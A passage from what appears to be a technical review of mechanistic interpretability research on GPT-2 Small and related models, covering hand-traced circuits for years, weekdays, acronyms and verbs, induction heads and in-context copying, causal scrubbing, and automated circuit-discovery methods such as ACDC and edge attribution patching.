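On the number sequence in the third row, the model also used MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11, and adding these to the circuit raised recovery to 90.3%. The two rows on reversed order are the most informative because there the circuit also accounts for some of the model's mistakes, which the published name circuit mostly fails to do. A war that ended in 1732 must have started earlier, but the model uses the circuit from the original task and predicts a later year. The circuit also runs on short lists of random years, where no particular answer is correct but the model still tends to predict a larger number.

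These results don't settle whether GPT-2 Small has learned to compare numbers. The MLP layers could work as a lookup table that maps each start year to a memorised set of later years. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and general arithmetic. The mechanism works in several kinds of sentence, but the model doesn't apply it to "is smaller than", where the same comparison would give a right answer.

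### Days, months and numbers in sequence

Head 9.1, the only head with a large direct effect on the year task, also appeared in a study of weekdays. In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues gave the model the seven prompts of the form "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" and concluded that two heads are mainly responsible for its answers. Head 9.1 is the only head whose output ranks the right day above the other six on every prompt. Head 10.3 copies the day already named, and MLP 9 seems to correct for this by lowering that day's logit.

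The model uses head 9.1 rather poorly. At the last word, the head puts on average only 0.21 of its attention on "Monday" and most of the rest on the start of the text. When Gould, Ho and colleagues forced all of its attention onto the day, the model's answers improved.

The number of components the task needs depends on what is done to the rest of the model. Gould and colleagues had to add heads 8.1, 8.6 and 8.8 to the two heads when they replaced the others with their averages over prompts such as "If today is house, tomorrow is". They also added 6.9 when they used averages over sentences of random words. They then built a much smaller circuit in which heads 9.1 and 10.3 received only the output of the first MLP layer, with their attention fixed on the day by hand, and MLP 9 processed the result. This circuit answered all seven prompts correctly. On months, it got eleven of twelve right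 and gave "Aug" instead of "August".

On numbers, however, the intact model did badly even on the numbers 1 to 10, whereas a simpler assembly built around head 9.1 answered 83 of 100 prompts correctly for the numbers 1 to 100. These assemblies show what the parts can do when researchers direct their attention and remove interference from the rest of the network. Because a faithful account of the number task would have to reproduce the intact model's failures, the assemblies don't measure how much of GPT-2 Small's own behaviour the parts explain.

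Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, turned this observation into a definition that applies to other models. They took a token such as "Monday", passed its embedding through the first MLP layer, and multiplied the result by a head's OV matrix and then the unembedding:

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E(token))

A successor head maps a token to the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". To qualify, a head must give the correct next token a higher logit than any other token of the same kind, for more than half the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including days, months, letters and the numbers up to 200. The study found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families. The definition uses only weights, so it describes what a head would output if it attended to the right token, but not how often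 it does so.

They studied the mechanism in a successor head in Pythia-1.4B, a model about eleven times the size of GPT-2 Small. A sparse autoencoder trained on the first MLP layer's output found features that track a number's last digit. One is active for "2", "32" and "172", and also for "February" and "second". Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 made the head predict "eighth". When the added digit was larger than the original, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. The edits failed for weekdays and letters.

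Successor heads also favour later members of a sequence over earlier ones, even when the later member isn't the next one. This bias may be why head 9.1 takes part in both the weekday and the year circuits, though the evidence for it comes mainly from Pythia. The last-digit features don't show the bias, so the feature-level account doesn't explain what produces it.

In real text, other words often separate the members of a sequence. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) looked for circuits that GPT-2 Small uses for numerals, number words and months alike. One prompt gives three people's birth months as February, March and April, each in its own short sentence, and stops just before the fourth person's month. The logit difference compares the correct answer, "May", with the last month mentioned, "April", so it doesn't measure how likely the model is to finish the sentence any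 other way.

### Three-letter acronyms

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied how the model produces three-letter acronyms, with one token per letter. For example, given "The Chief Executive Officer" and an opening bracket, it has to produce "CEO". They scored each letter separately, with the correct earlier letters already in the prompt, so each test had a one-token answer. The logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit among the wrong capital letters averaged 2.22 over 800 prompts.

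Eight heads make up the circuit. The most important are the four "letter movers", 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4, which attend to the capital letter of the next word and copy it. Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 pass information from one word to the next, and 5.8 helps move it to the position where the model makes its prediction. When every other head was replaced by its average over the dataset, the circuit scored slightly higher than the full model. García-Carrasco and colleagues also patched the MLP layers and judged them irrelevant. Their final test ablated all the heads and then restored these eight, so the MLP layers apparently kept running.

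The letter movers also need information about word order. Swapping the position embeddings of the first and third words barely changed where head 8.11 attended. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, early tokens tend to put more of their attention on the start of the text, and head 8.11 seems to rely on this difference. When García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the first and third words' attention to the start of the text in selected heads, the model tended to give the third word's letter first.

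The high score applies to an easy version of the task. The tokenizer splits every word in the dataset into a capital letter and a remainder, such as "C" and "ane" for "Cane", so the head only has to copy the letter's token. Only 381 of 6,775 common nouns split this way. García-Carrasco and colleagues report the same findings with made-up words, but those also began with a capital letter as a separate token.

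Their second paper, *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), used words that are single tokens, such as "Slam" and "Quick", so the model has to know how each word is spelled. They found the weaknesses by automated search, not by predicting them from the circuit. The search changed the third word until the model got its letter wrong, and collected 1,000 such failures. Words beginning with A and S were heavily over-represented. They then used the circuit to look for the cause and found that head 10.10 was promoting the letter Q on these prompts, for reasons that remain unexplained.

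### Pronouns and verbs

Work on grammar in GPT-2 Small has produced less clearly defined circuits. Mathwin, Corlouer and colleagues (2023) traced how the model predicts gendered pronouns, and they describe the circuit as preliminary in their title. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) used three methods to locate the components responsible for gender bias. They wanted to change the biased behaviour without making the model worse at language in general, which requires finding the right components but not explaining what each one does.

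For verbs, David Demitri Africa tested in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* whether the model prefers "walks" to "walk" after "Alice", and then made the sentences harder. He varied six conditions, such as number, tense and negation, for a total of 6,400 prompts. A greedy search ranked the heads by their effect and kept adding those that improved accuracy, with the remaining heads resample-ablated. Guessing between two verb forms gives 50%, so the last column of the table shows how much of the model's accuracy above 50% the circuit keeps:

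| Sentences | Heads in circuit | Circuit accuracy | Model accuracy | Share above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic ("Alice walks") | 12 | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Plural subject | 23 | 53% | 88% | 8% |
| Negation | 29 | 53% | 91% | 7% |
| Opening word ("Surprisingly, Alice") | 82 | 78% | 91% | 68% |
| Pronoun subject | 22 | 57% | 88% | 18% |
| Past tense | 55 | 63% | 86% | 36% |
| Irregular verb | 97 | 82% | 93% | 74% |
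| All conditions combined | 125 | 80% | 100% | 60% |

For plurals and negation, the circuit does little better than chance. The circuit for the combined sentences contains 87% of the model's heads and still loses a fifth of the accuracy, so it hardly narrows down where the behaviour comes from. Africa suggests that the greedy search missed heads that help only in combination. He also left out the MLP layers, which may handle part of the grammar.

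The shares are also rough because the same paper elsewhere puts the intact model's accuracy at 73% on plurals and 62% on irregular verbs, well below the figures in the table. Even on the basic sentences the model isn't very good at the task, perhaps because many things other than a present-tense verb can follow a bare "Alice". Africa sorted the twelve basic heads by what they attend to, but cautions that some may just attend to the first word, whatever it is.

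### Function arguments in a smaller model

Some researchers have avoided the problem of MLP layers by choosing a model without any. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) studies how such a model completes a docstring, which is a description of a function that lists its arguments in order. If the function takes "load", "size" and "file", and the docstring has already described the first two, the next name should be "file". The model has to find the arguments in the definition, identify which ones the docstring has already covered, and copy the next.

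The circuit has three levels of attention heads, each using the output of the previous level. Head 1.4 attends roughly to the previous token in one part of the prompt and acts as an induction head in another. As in the acronym circuit, one of the heads derives positional information from the causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones.

Heimersheim and Janiak believe they found most of the core mechanism, but the circuit recovers at most about half of the model's performance. They measured this by patching whole heads, according to *Docstring official*, a software documentation page that reproduces their circuit. Patching a whole head keeps all its connections, including any that the written account doesn't mention, so the test is more lenient than one that restores only the described connections. Even without MLP layers to explain, the attention heads were hard to account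 for.

### The circuits side by side

| Behaviour | Model | Components | Share recovered | Ablation | MLP layers included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name in a sentence (IOI) | GPT-2 Small | 26 heads | 87% of logit difference | Mean, over three-name prompts | No, left running |
| Later year | GPT-2 Small | 7 heads, MLPs 8–11 | 89.5% of probability difference | Resample, start year changed to 01 | Yes |
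| Next weekday | GPT-2 Small | Heads 9.1 and 10.3, MLPs 0 and 9 | 7 of 7 prompts right, with attention set by hand | Other parts bypassed or set to zero | Yes, two |
| Three-letter acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | About 100% of logit difference | Mean, over the dataset | No, judged irrelevant |
| Verb form, basic | GPT-2 Small | 12 heads | 65% accuracy, against 70% | Resample | No |
| Verb form, all conditions | GPT-2 Small | 125 heads | 80% accuracy, against 100% | Resample | No |
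| Next argument in a docstring | Four-layer attention-only model | Attention heads in three levels | Up to half of performance | Patching of whole heads | Model has none |

The scores in the fourth column use different metrics and ablations, so they can't be ranked or averaged. For example, the acronym circuit's 100% and the year circuit's 89.5% don't show which account is more complete, because the acronym test left the MLP layers intact, while the year test fed misleading input to most of the model.

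The circuits also share attention heads. Head 8.11 copies letters in acronyms and years in date ranges. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 belong to both the name circuit and the year circuit, and five of the eight acronym heads also appear in the name circuit. The head counts of the name, year, weekday and acronym circuits add up to 43, but only 34 of these heads are distinct, or 24% of the model's 144. The circuits describe what those 34 heads do on only a few kinds of prompt.

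### How researchers chose the tasks

All these behaviours are narrow, largely by design. In an appendix on applying their method to other problems, Hanna and colleagues advise choosing a task that the model can solve, that has clearly separate right and wrong answers, and that needs only one step of prediction. They expect simpler tasks to give more interpretable results, and they warn that on a complex task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model might use different circuits for different questions. This is sound advice for finding a circuit, but it also makes the published circuits a poor sample of what the model does, because researchers picked tasks on which they expected to succeed.

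The same selection happens again within each dataset. Names and objects are single tokens in the name task, common years are missing from the year task, and each acronym word must begin with a capital letter that is a separate token. These restrictions keep the prompts aligned so that researchers can patch or average them position by position. The verb study comes closest to testing the effect of more varied sentences, and there the circuit grew from 12 heads to 125. This is only one study, and its crude search method may account for some of the growth. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a high score on one template would carry over to the broader ability the template is meant to represent.

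None of these tracing studies estimates how often its task comes up in ordinary text, so their scores don't show how much of the model's overall prediction the circuits explain. *Successor Heads* provides partial evidence from another model, Pythia-1.4B. Gould and colleagues ran it on 128 random extracts from The Pile, a large collection of training text, and looked at where its successor head reduced the loss. They attributed 38.2% of that reduction to places where the next token continued a sequence, the task by which the head was identified. Other parts came from acronyms, copying and choosing larger numbers, and 28.7% fitted none of their categories. These are shares of one head's contribution, so they don't show how much of the text involves sequences.

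## Induction heads and how much of in-context copying they carry

The circuits described so far each handle one kind of prompt. Induction heads are attention heads that work on any tokens, because the rule they follow ignores what the tokens mean. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they predict B after the next A. Some induction heads also belong to the name circuit, where they point to a position instead of copying a word.

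### How two heads copy a token

In the meaningless string "plum radio frost plum", "radio" followed the first "plum", so the rule predicts "radio" again. If each word is a single token, the mechanism takes three steps:

1. At "radio", a previous-token head attends to "plum" and records in the residual stream that the token before this one was "plum".
2. At the second "plum", an induction head in a later layer produces a query that matches positions preceded by "plum". The position of "radio" carries that record, so the head attends there.
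3. The induction head copies "radio" into the stream at the second "plum", which raises the logit for "radio" as the next token.

One head can't do this alone. It computes each attention score from the residual streams at two positions, and the stream at "radio" has no information about the preceding token until a head in an earlier layer adds it. This is why Elhage and colleagues, who discovered the mechanism in 2021, found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones.

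They explained it with the QK and OV matrices. If x_i is the embedding of the token at position i, the previous-token head adds W_OV^prev · x_{j−1} to the stream at position j. The induction head's attention score from i to j then includes the term

x_iᵀ · W_QK · W_OV^prev · x_{j−1}

This term is large when the current token is the same as the token before position j, provided the two matrices together match each token with itself. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the first head's output enters the second head's keys. The identity of "radio" hardly affects where the head attends, but it determines what the head's OV matrix copies.

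A matrix that maps tokens to tokens tends to pair each token with itself when its eigenvalues are mostly positive. In the small models of the 2021 study, every induction head had such matrices for both matching and copying, so researchers could identify these heads from their weights without running the model.

GPT-2 may also do the matching in a second way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and brings back its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This route changes the induction head's query instead of its keys and depends on GPT-2's position embeddings. The models that Elhage and colleagues analysed don't add position information to the residual stream, so an explanation that is nearly complete for them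 may cover only part of what GPT-2 does.

### A jump early in training

Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as a model's tendency to predict later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more preceding text to use. They measure it as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts, so a more negative score means more in-context learning.

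"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines induction heads by their behaviour, because analysing weights is much harder in models with MLP layers. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and its output must raise that token's logit. Using random tokens rules out heads that merely attend to plausible next words. Heads meet these conditions to different degrees, so the number of induction heads in a model depends on the threshold chosen.

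"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. In every one with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly. The drop in loss from the 50th token of the context to the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats and stayed near that value for the rest of training. In the larger models this happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. The one-layer models did not form induction heads, and their in-context learning did not improve abruptly.

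The changes in individual predictions fit the explanation. Olsson and colleagues compared a model before and after the jump on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. After the jump, the model was better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice before.

Two things that appear together may still have a common cause. Perhaps models learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, and induction is only one of several abilities that result. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that induction would need only one layer. In the altered models, each head's key at a position is a learned mixture of the keys for the current and the previous token:

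new key at j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_{j−1}

Here s lies between 0 and 1. This mixture does the previous-token head's job. One-layer models with the change did go through the jump, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. The experiment shows that access to the previous token is enough to cause the improvement in very small models. In larger models, other mechanisms could also contribute to it.

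### Knocking the heads out

More direct evidence comes from over 50,000 ablations of single heads in models with one to six layers. Olsson and colleagues ran each model and saved every attention pattern. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all heads forced to use the saved patterns. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads.

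This procedure measures only part of what a head does. Later heads keep their original attention patterns, so the induction head still attends to the right position after a previous-token head is removed. The test therefore does not measure the previous-token head's main role in the mechanism.

Removing most of the other heads increased the in-context learning score, even though it damaged the model. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context. When it loses the general knowledge, the context makes more of a difference, and the gap between early and late tokens widens.

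They rate their own evidence as follows, taking the strongest argument for each claim:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

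The case for induction heads is strongest in models without MLP layers because their logits are, apart from a rescaling, a sum of one term per head and one term for the direct path from the current token. The direct path can't use earlier text, so all in-context learning has to come from the heads, and removing a head subtracts its contribution. Two-layer models also have hardly any other components that could explain in-context learning. They have simpler copying heads, but so do one-layer models, which never show the sudden improvement in in-context learning.

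In models with MLP layers, removing a head can give a misleading measure of its importance. If a neuron uses input from two heads but works fairly well with one, removing either head understates that head's importance. Removing a head can also disable a neuron by shifting its usual input, which overstates the head's importance if it passed on nothing useful. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their larger models because they would have taken too much compute. Those models have 13 million to 13 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, a range that includes GPT-2 Small, with 85 million. In 2022, therefore, the case that induction heads do most of the in-context learning in a model like GPT-2 Small rested on correlation and on analogy with smaller models.

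### Testing the explanation itself

Ablating a head shows that the model needs it, but the head might be doing something other than induction. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the proposed rule by writing it out by hand. In two-layer attention-only models, he replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the damage from ablating that head this avoided. His results appear in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues:

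| Head | Idealised attention | Share of the head's effect on loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Always the previous token | 99% |
| Induction head, simple rule | The first token of the text, and any token that followed an earlier copy of the current one | About 65% |
| Induction head, refined rule | The same, plus matches on the last two tokens | About 75% |

The previous-token head's attention is therefore almost fully explained in these models. For the induction head, the textbook rule leaves about a third of the effect unexplained, and adding the longer match explains another 10 points. Scherlis also found that the head's OV matrix does some fuzzy matching between tokens with similar meanings, so "copying" is a simplification too. All three figures are shares of one head's effect, and the test left each head's OV matrix unchanged. The 75% score therefore measures only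 how well the rule explains where the head attends, not how well it explains the whole mechanism or the model's predictions.

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* described a more general test, covering what information a component passes on as well as where it attends. A hypothesis about a circuit implies that certain inputs are interchangeable at certain points in the model. Researchers replace each activation with one from any input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent at that point, and check whether the model behaves as before.

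In the plum example, suppose the hypothesis is that the previous-token head's output at "radio" matters only because it identifies the preceding token, "plum". Then researchers should be able to replace it with the head's output at any other token that follows "plum", such as "tree" in "a plum tree", without raising the loss. If the loss goes up, the original output contained something else that the model was using. If an activation is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its replacement can come from any text.

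Ordinary resample ablation can show that this head matters, and causal scrubbing can also show that the one-line description of its output is wrong. But the result depends on how much the hypothesis claims. A hypothesis that treats no two inputs as equivalent permits no replacements, so it passes perfectly while explaining nothing. The paper version of *causal scrubbing* therefore recommends starting with a broad hypothesis that fits the model's behaviour, then making it more specific while tracking the score.

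Redwood used causal scrubbing to study the induction heads of a two-layer attention-only model. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* scores each hypothesis by the percentage of loss recovered and presents the work as an initial foray into how induction works in small models. The researchers also used scrubbing to develop the hypothesis, checking the scrubbed model's attention patterns and predictions for what they had left out. This is a sensible way to improve an explanation, but a hypothesis adjusted this way needs confirmation on fresh text or in another model.

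### Copying in GPT-2 Small

The best measurements of induction in GPT-2 Small itself are more recent and come from Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the work on the name circuit.) Each prompt in this study consists of a start token, 128 random tokens, and an exact copy of those 128. The measure is

induction gain = average loss on the first block − average loss on the second block

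The model can't predict the first block, and it can predict the second only by copying. Over 32 prompts, GPT-2 Small had a loss of 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the second, a drop of 12.40. It typically gave the right token in the second block a probability of about 81%. The loss on the first block is higher than the 10.8 nats it would get by giving every token equal probability, because the model was trained to predict real text.

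Wang picked the five heads that attended most strongly to the token after the earlier copy: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10. All but 7.2 also appear in the year circuit. He froze their outputs at their averages, a form of mean ablation, and did the same for several larger sets. For each set, he also froze five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. He measured the damage to performance on ordinary text as the rise in loss on a sample from The Pile.

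| Heads frozen | Number | Induction gain destroyed | Median for random sets | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 nats |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 nats |
| Rest of the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 nats |
| Group without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 nats |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 nats |

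The first row supports the claim that these five heads matter far more to copying than most heads do. But the remaining 39.2% doesn't measure how much copying other heads do in the intact model, because those heads may contribute more once the five are frozen. The backup name movers already showed this kind of self-repair.

The share also measures the gain in nats, not the fraction of tokens copied correctly. With the five heads frozen, the loss on the second block rises from 0.21 to 7.65 nats, so the typical probability of the right token falls from 81% to about 0.05%. That is still about 130 times its probability in the first block, which is why 39.2% of the gain remains. But the model would probably not repeat much of the sequence if it had to generate it.

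### A group of heads found from the weights

The group of 30 comes from a map of which components could pass information to which. For a matrix W through which one head writes to the residual stream and a matrix R through which a later head reads from it, Wang computed

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is high when the reader is sensitive to the directions in which the writer writes. Elhage and colleagues had used the same score on a few heads in small models. Wang applied it to all pairs of heads in different layers, with separate scores for queries, keys and values. Of 28,512 possible connections, he kept the 1,051 that were unusually strong for their kind and distance. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the connected heads into five groups.

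The algorithm put all five induction heads in the same group, along with two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 9.9. Head 4.11, which also acts as a previous-token head in the name circuit, had the strongest connection into the keys of every induction head. The 2021 account predicts this wiring, and the algorithm found it without any information about what the heads do.

However, Wang chose to ablate this group because he already knew from the heads' behaviour that it contained the induction heads, so the weights alone didn't identify it as the group for copying. He didn't ablate the other four groups. Running the clustering algorithm with other random seeds gave similar but not identical groups, although the induction heads always stayed together.

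The 94.7% figure shows that GPT-2 Small can hardly copy without these 30 heads, and the random sets show that freezing 30 heads doesn't normally have this effect. Wang never ran the group with the rest of the model ablated, so we don't know whether the 30 heads can copy without the others. In circuit terms, the result is evidence that the heads are necessary, but there is no faithfulness score. The group also makes up 21% of the model's heads, and we can't tell what a head contributes from its being in the group.

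Freezing smaller sets of heads shows how much their functions overlap. Freezing head 4.11 alone destroys 1.9% of the gain, and freezing the other 24 heads outside the induction heads destroys 13.5%. Freezing all 25 destroys 72.9%, although the five induction heads are still running. Head 4.11 thus seems to matter much only when the others aren't working. Other heads may also supply information about the previous token, or the induction heads may fall back on the position-shifting route, but Wang's experiments don't distinguish these possibilities. The result for the 24 heads alone is also hard to interpret, because freezing one of the random sets used for comparison destroyed 36.1%.

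The share of the gain that depends on the top five induction heads varies a good deal between models. Freezing them removed 60.0% of the gain in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 41.3% in one with 2.8 billion. It removed only 4.7% in GPT-2 Medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 Large, although both are smaller than the second Pythia model. Freezing the corresponding groups in these two GPT-2 models still removed 93.4% and 108.5%, but the group in GPT-2 Large has 184 heads, and freezing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. Freezing random sets of that size also removed more than 20% of the gain. GPT-2 Medium and Large either have more heads that can copy from context or compensate better when a few are frozen.

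Copying also depends somewhat on a large number of MLP neurons, which the two-head mechanism leaves out. Wang ranked neurons by how strongly their outputs connect to the five induction heads. Freezing the top 100 removed only 0.6% of the gain, but freezing the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random sets.

### Deleting two directions of the residual stream

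Wang also tried to stop copying by removing directions from the residual stream while leaving every head in place. He first looked for directions that many heads read from or write to, scoring a direction by summing its coupling with all the attention heads' matrices and with the embedding, position and unembedding matrices. From the ten highest-scoring directions, he chose the two most closely tied to position and least tied to token identity, because he reasoned that a head needs position information to find what came before or after a token.

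If V is the matrix whose two columns are these directions, the deletion replaces the stream x with

x − V · Vᵀ · x

before every layer and again before the unembedding. Wang compared the result with deleting other pairs of directions from GPT-2 Small:

| Two directions deleted | Induction gain destroyed | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's pair | 92.3% | 1.6 nats |
| The two along which activations vary most | 87.4% | 7.0 nats |
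| The two coordinates with the largest activations | 57.5% | 4.2 nats |
| The two main directions of the position embeddings | 31.3% | 0.4 nats |
| Random pair | 0.2% | 0.1 nats |

Deleting two of 768 directions stops nearly all copying. After the deletion, the loss on the second block was 11.89 nats, close to the 12.84 on the first, so the model had nearly stopped benefiting from the repeat. When Wang instead deleted the two directions along which activations vary most, the loss on the first block rose by almost 6 nats as well, a sign of general damage.

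However, deleting Wang's pair of directions doesn't affect only induction. It raises loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, which reduces the typical probability of the true next token to about a fifth of what it was. Freezing the 30 heads removed slightly more of the gain and raised loss by less than a third as much. The deletion experiment supports the claim that copying depends on information in these two directions. It doesn't show that induction happens there, because the deletion affects the input of every head and neuron at every layer, and many other processes depend on token position.

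The same method removed between 82% and 96% of the gain in five other models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. In the three Pythia models among them, it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8 to 10 nats, leaving them little ability to predict text at all.

### Random tokens and ordinary text

Random tokens isolate copying well because the model has no other way to predict the second block, but this also makes them a poor sample of in-context learning. In ordinary text, earlier sentences can reveal the language, subject or style, which makes later words easier to predict even if no phrase occurs twice. People also use "in-context learning" to mean a model's ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Wang acknowledges that his tests rely only on copying.

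Induction heads may contribute to these broader abilities. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found heads that copy random sequences and also match more abstract patterns. One attends to the corresponding word when the same sentence appears in English, French and German. Another works on lists in which a number labels each kind of combination, such as a month with an animal or a colour with a fruit, and puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same kind of combination. These selected examples, from a model roughly a hundred times the size of GPT-2 Small, make a wider role for induction heads plausible but don't show how much of in-context learning that role covers.

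The score based on the 50th and 500th tokens is closer to ordinary use, but it is coarse. It is about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters, because the large model gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score does not cover. A mechanism could therefore account for the whole 0.4 nats and still explain little of what makes the larger model better at using context.

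When Wang freezes the five GPT-2 Small heads whose removal destroys 60.8% of the gain on random tokens, the loss on ordinary text from The Pile rises by 0.09 nats, measured on 32 extracts of 256 tokens. This lowers the typical probability of the true next token by about 9%. The effect is much smaller on ordinary text partly because it offers fewer chances to copy, and partly because the model often has other ways to predict a repeated word. The 0.09 nats also includes the heads' other functions, such as picking out the start year in a date range, and it may understate their role if other heads compensate.

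## Circuits found by search algorithms

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, and it usually produces a list of heads and their roles, not a full list of the connections between them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that automates the step in which researchers patch activations until they can remove nothing more. Researchers still have to choose the behaviour, the prompts and the metric.

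### Thirty-two thousand edges

The search runs over the edges between components. Researchers can change what an earlier component adds to one later component's input without changing what it adds to the inputs of the others.

Each attention head has three inputs, and in layer ℓ each input has 1 + 13ℓ possible sources: the input embedding and the 13 components of each earlier layer. Over all twelve layers, this gives 31,320 edges into heads. Another 1,014 lead into MLP layers and 157 into the logits, for a total of 32,491. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses this total. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923, apparently because they add three edges inside each head. On either count, about 95% of edges end at attention heads, so a circuit's share of edges gives little idea of how much it relies on MLP layers.

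Any subset of these edges could be the circuit, and the number of subsets has 9,781 digits. Every algorithm therefore needs a shortcut.

### ACDC

ACDC tests edges one at a time:

1. Run the model on a corrupted version of each prompt and save all activations.
2. Start at the logits and work back towards the input, taking each component's incoming edges in turn.
3. Replace what the edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt, and measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the graph that remains.
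4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The threshold limits the loss from each removal but not the total loss, so many small losses can add up.

On 100 prompts from the year task, ACDC kept 68 edges, or 0.2% of the graph. All 68 belong to the circuit traced by hand, and they cover all five of its component types. Conmy and colleagues counted 262 edges in their version of the hand-traced circuit, so ACDC kept about a quarter of it. This run used the probability difference instead of KL divergence. They report no faithfulness score for the 68 edges, so the result doesn't show that these edges are enough to do the task.

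For the name task, Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template. ACDC returned a circuit with nine heads, all of them among the 26 found by hand. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about whether the previous-token heads are among the nine. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and included the negative name movers, along with heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that aren't in the hand-traced circuit. When they used logit difference as the metric, ACDC missed the negative name movers at every threshold, because removing these heads improves that score.

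ACDC can also miss redundant components. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. ACDC removes whichever head it tests first, because the other still produces the output, and then has to keep the second. The resulting circuit therefore contains only one of the two heads, and the order of testing determines which.

### Estimating every edge at once

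ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge it tests. In Khadka's comparison of methods on GPT-2 Small, this came to between 3,401 and 19,940 runs per behaviour. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives the edge from component u to component v the score

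score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u)ᵀ · ∂L/∂(input of v)

Here z_u is u's output on the clean prompt, z′_u is its output on the corrupted one, and L measures performance on the task. The gradient is the rate at which L changes as v's input changes, so multiplying it by the difference between the two outputs estimates the effect of swapping them. One backward pass computes the gradients for all components, so scoring all 32,000 edges takes only that pass and one forward pass on each prompt. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores.

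Syed and colleagues judged EAP by how well its ranking separates the edges of hand-traced circuits from the rest, and it did better than ACDC on two of three tasks. But its scores were poor estimates of the effect of patching each edge. In the four-layer docstring model, which is small enough to patch every edge directly, the estimated and true effects had an R² of only 0.27. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most of the graph and ACDC to search what is left.

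One source of error is that EAP measures the slope at a single point. If L is flat around the clean activation but changes steeply further on, EAP gives the edge a score near zero even though swapping the activation would change L substantially. When L is KL divergence, every edge gets a score of zero. The unaltered model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so all the gradients at that point are zero.

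The 2024 paper by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov repairs this with integrated gradients, a technique from earlier work on which input words affect a prediction. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u)ᵀ · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂L/∂(input of v), measured at blend k

Blend k lies k/m of the way from the corrupted prompt's embeddings to the clean prompt's, for k from 1 to m. Five blends were enough in practice.

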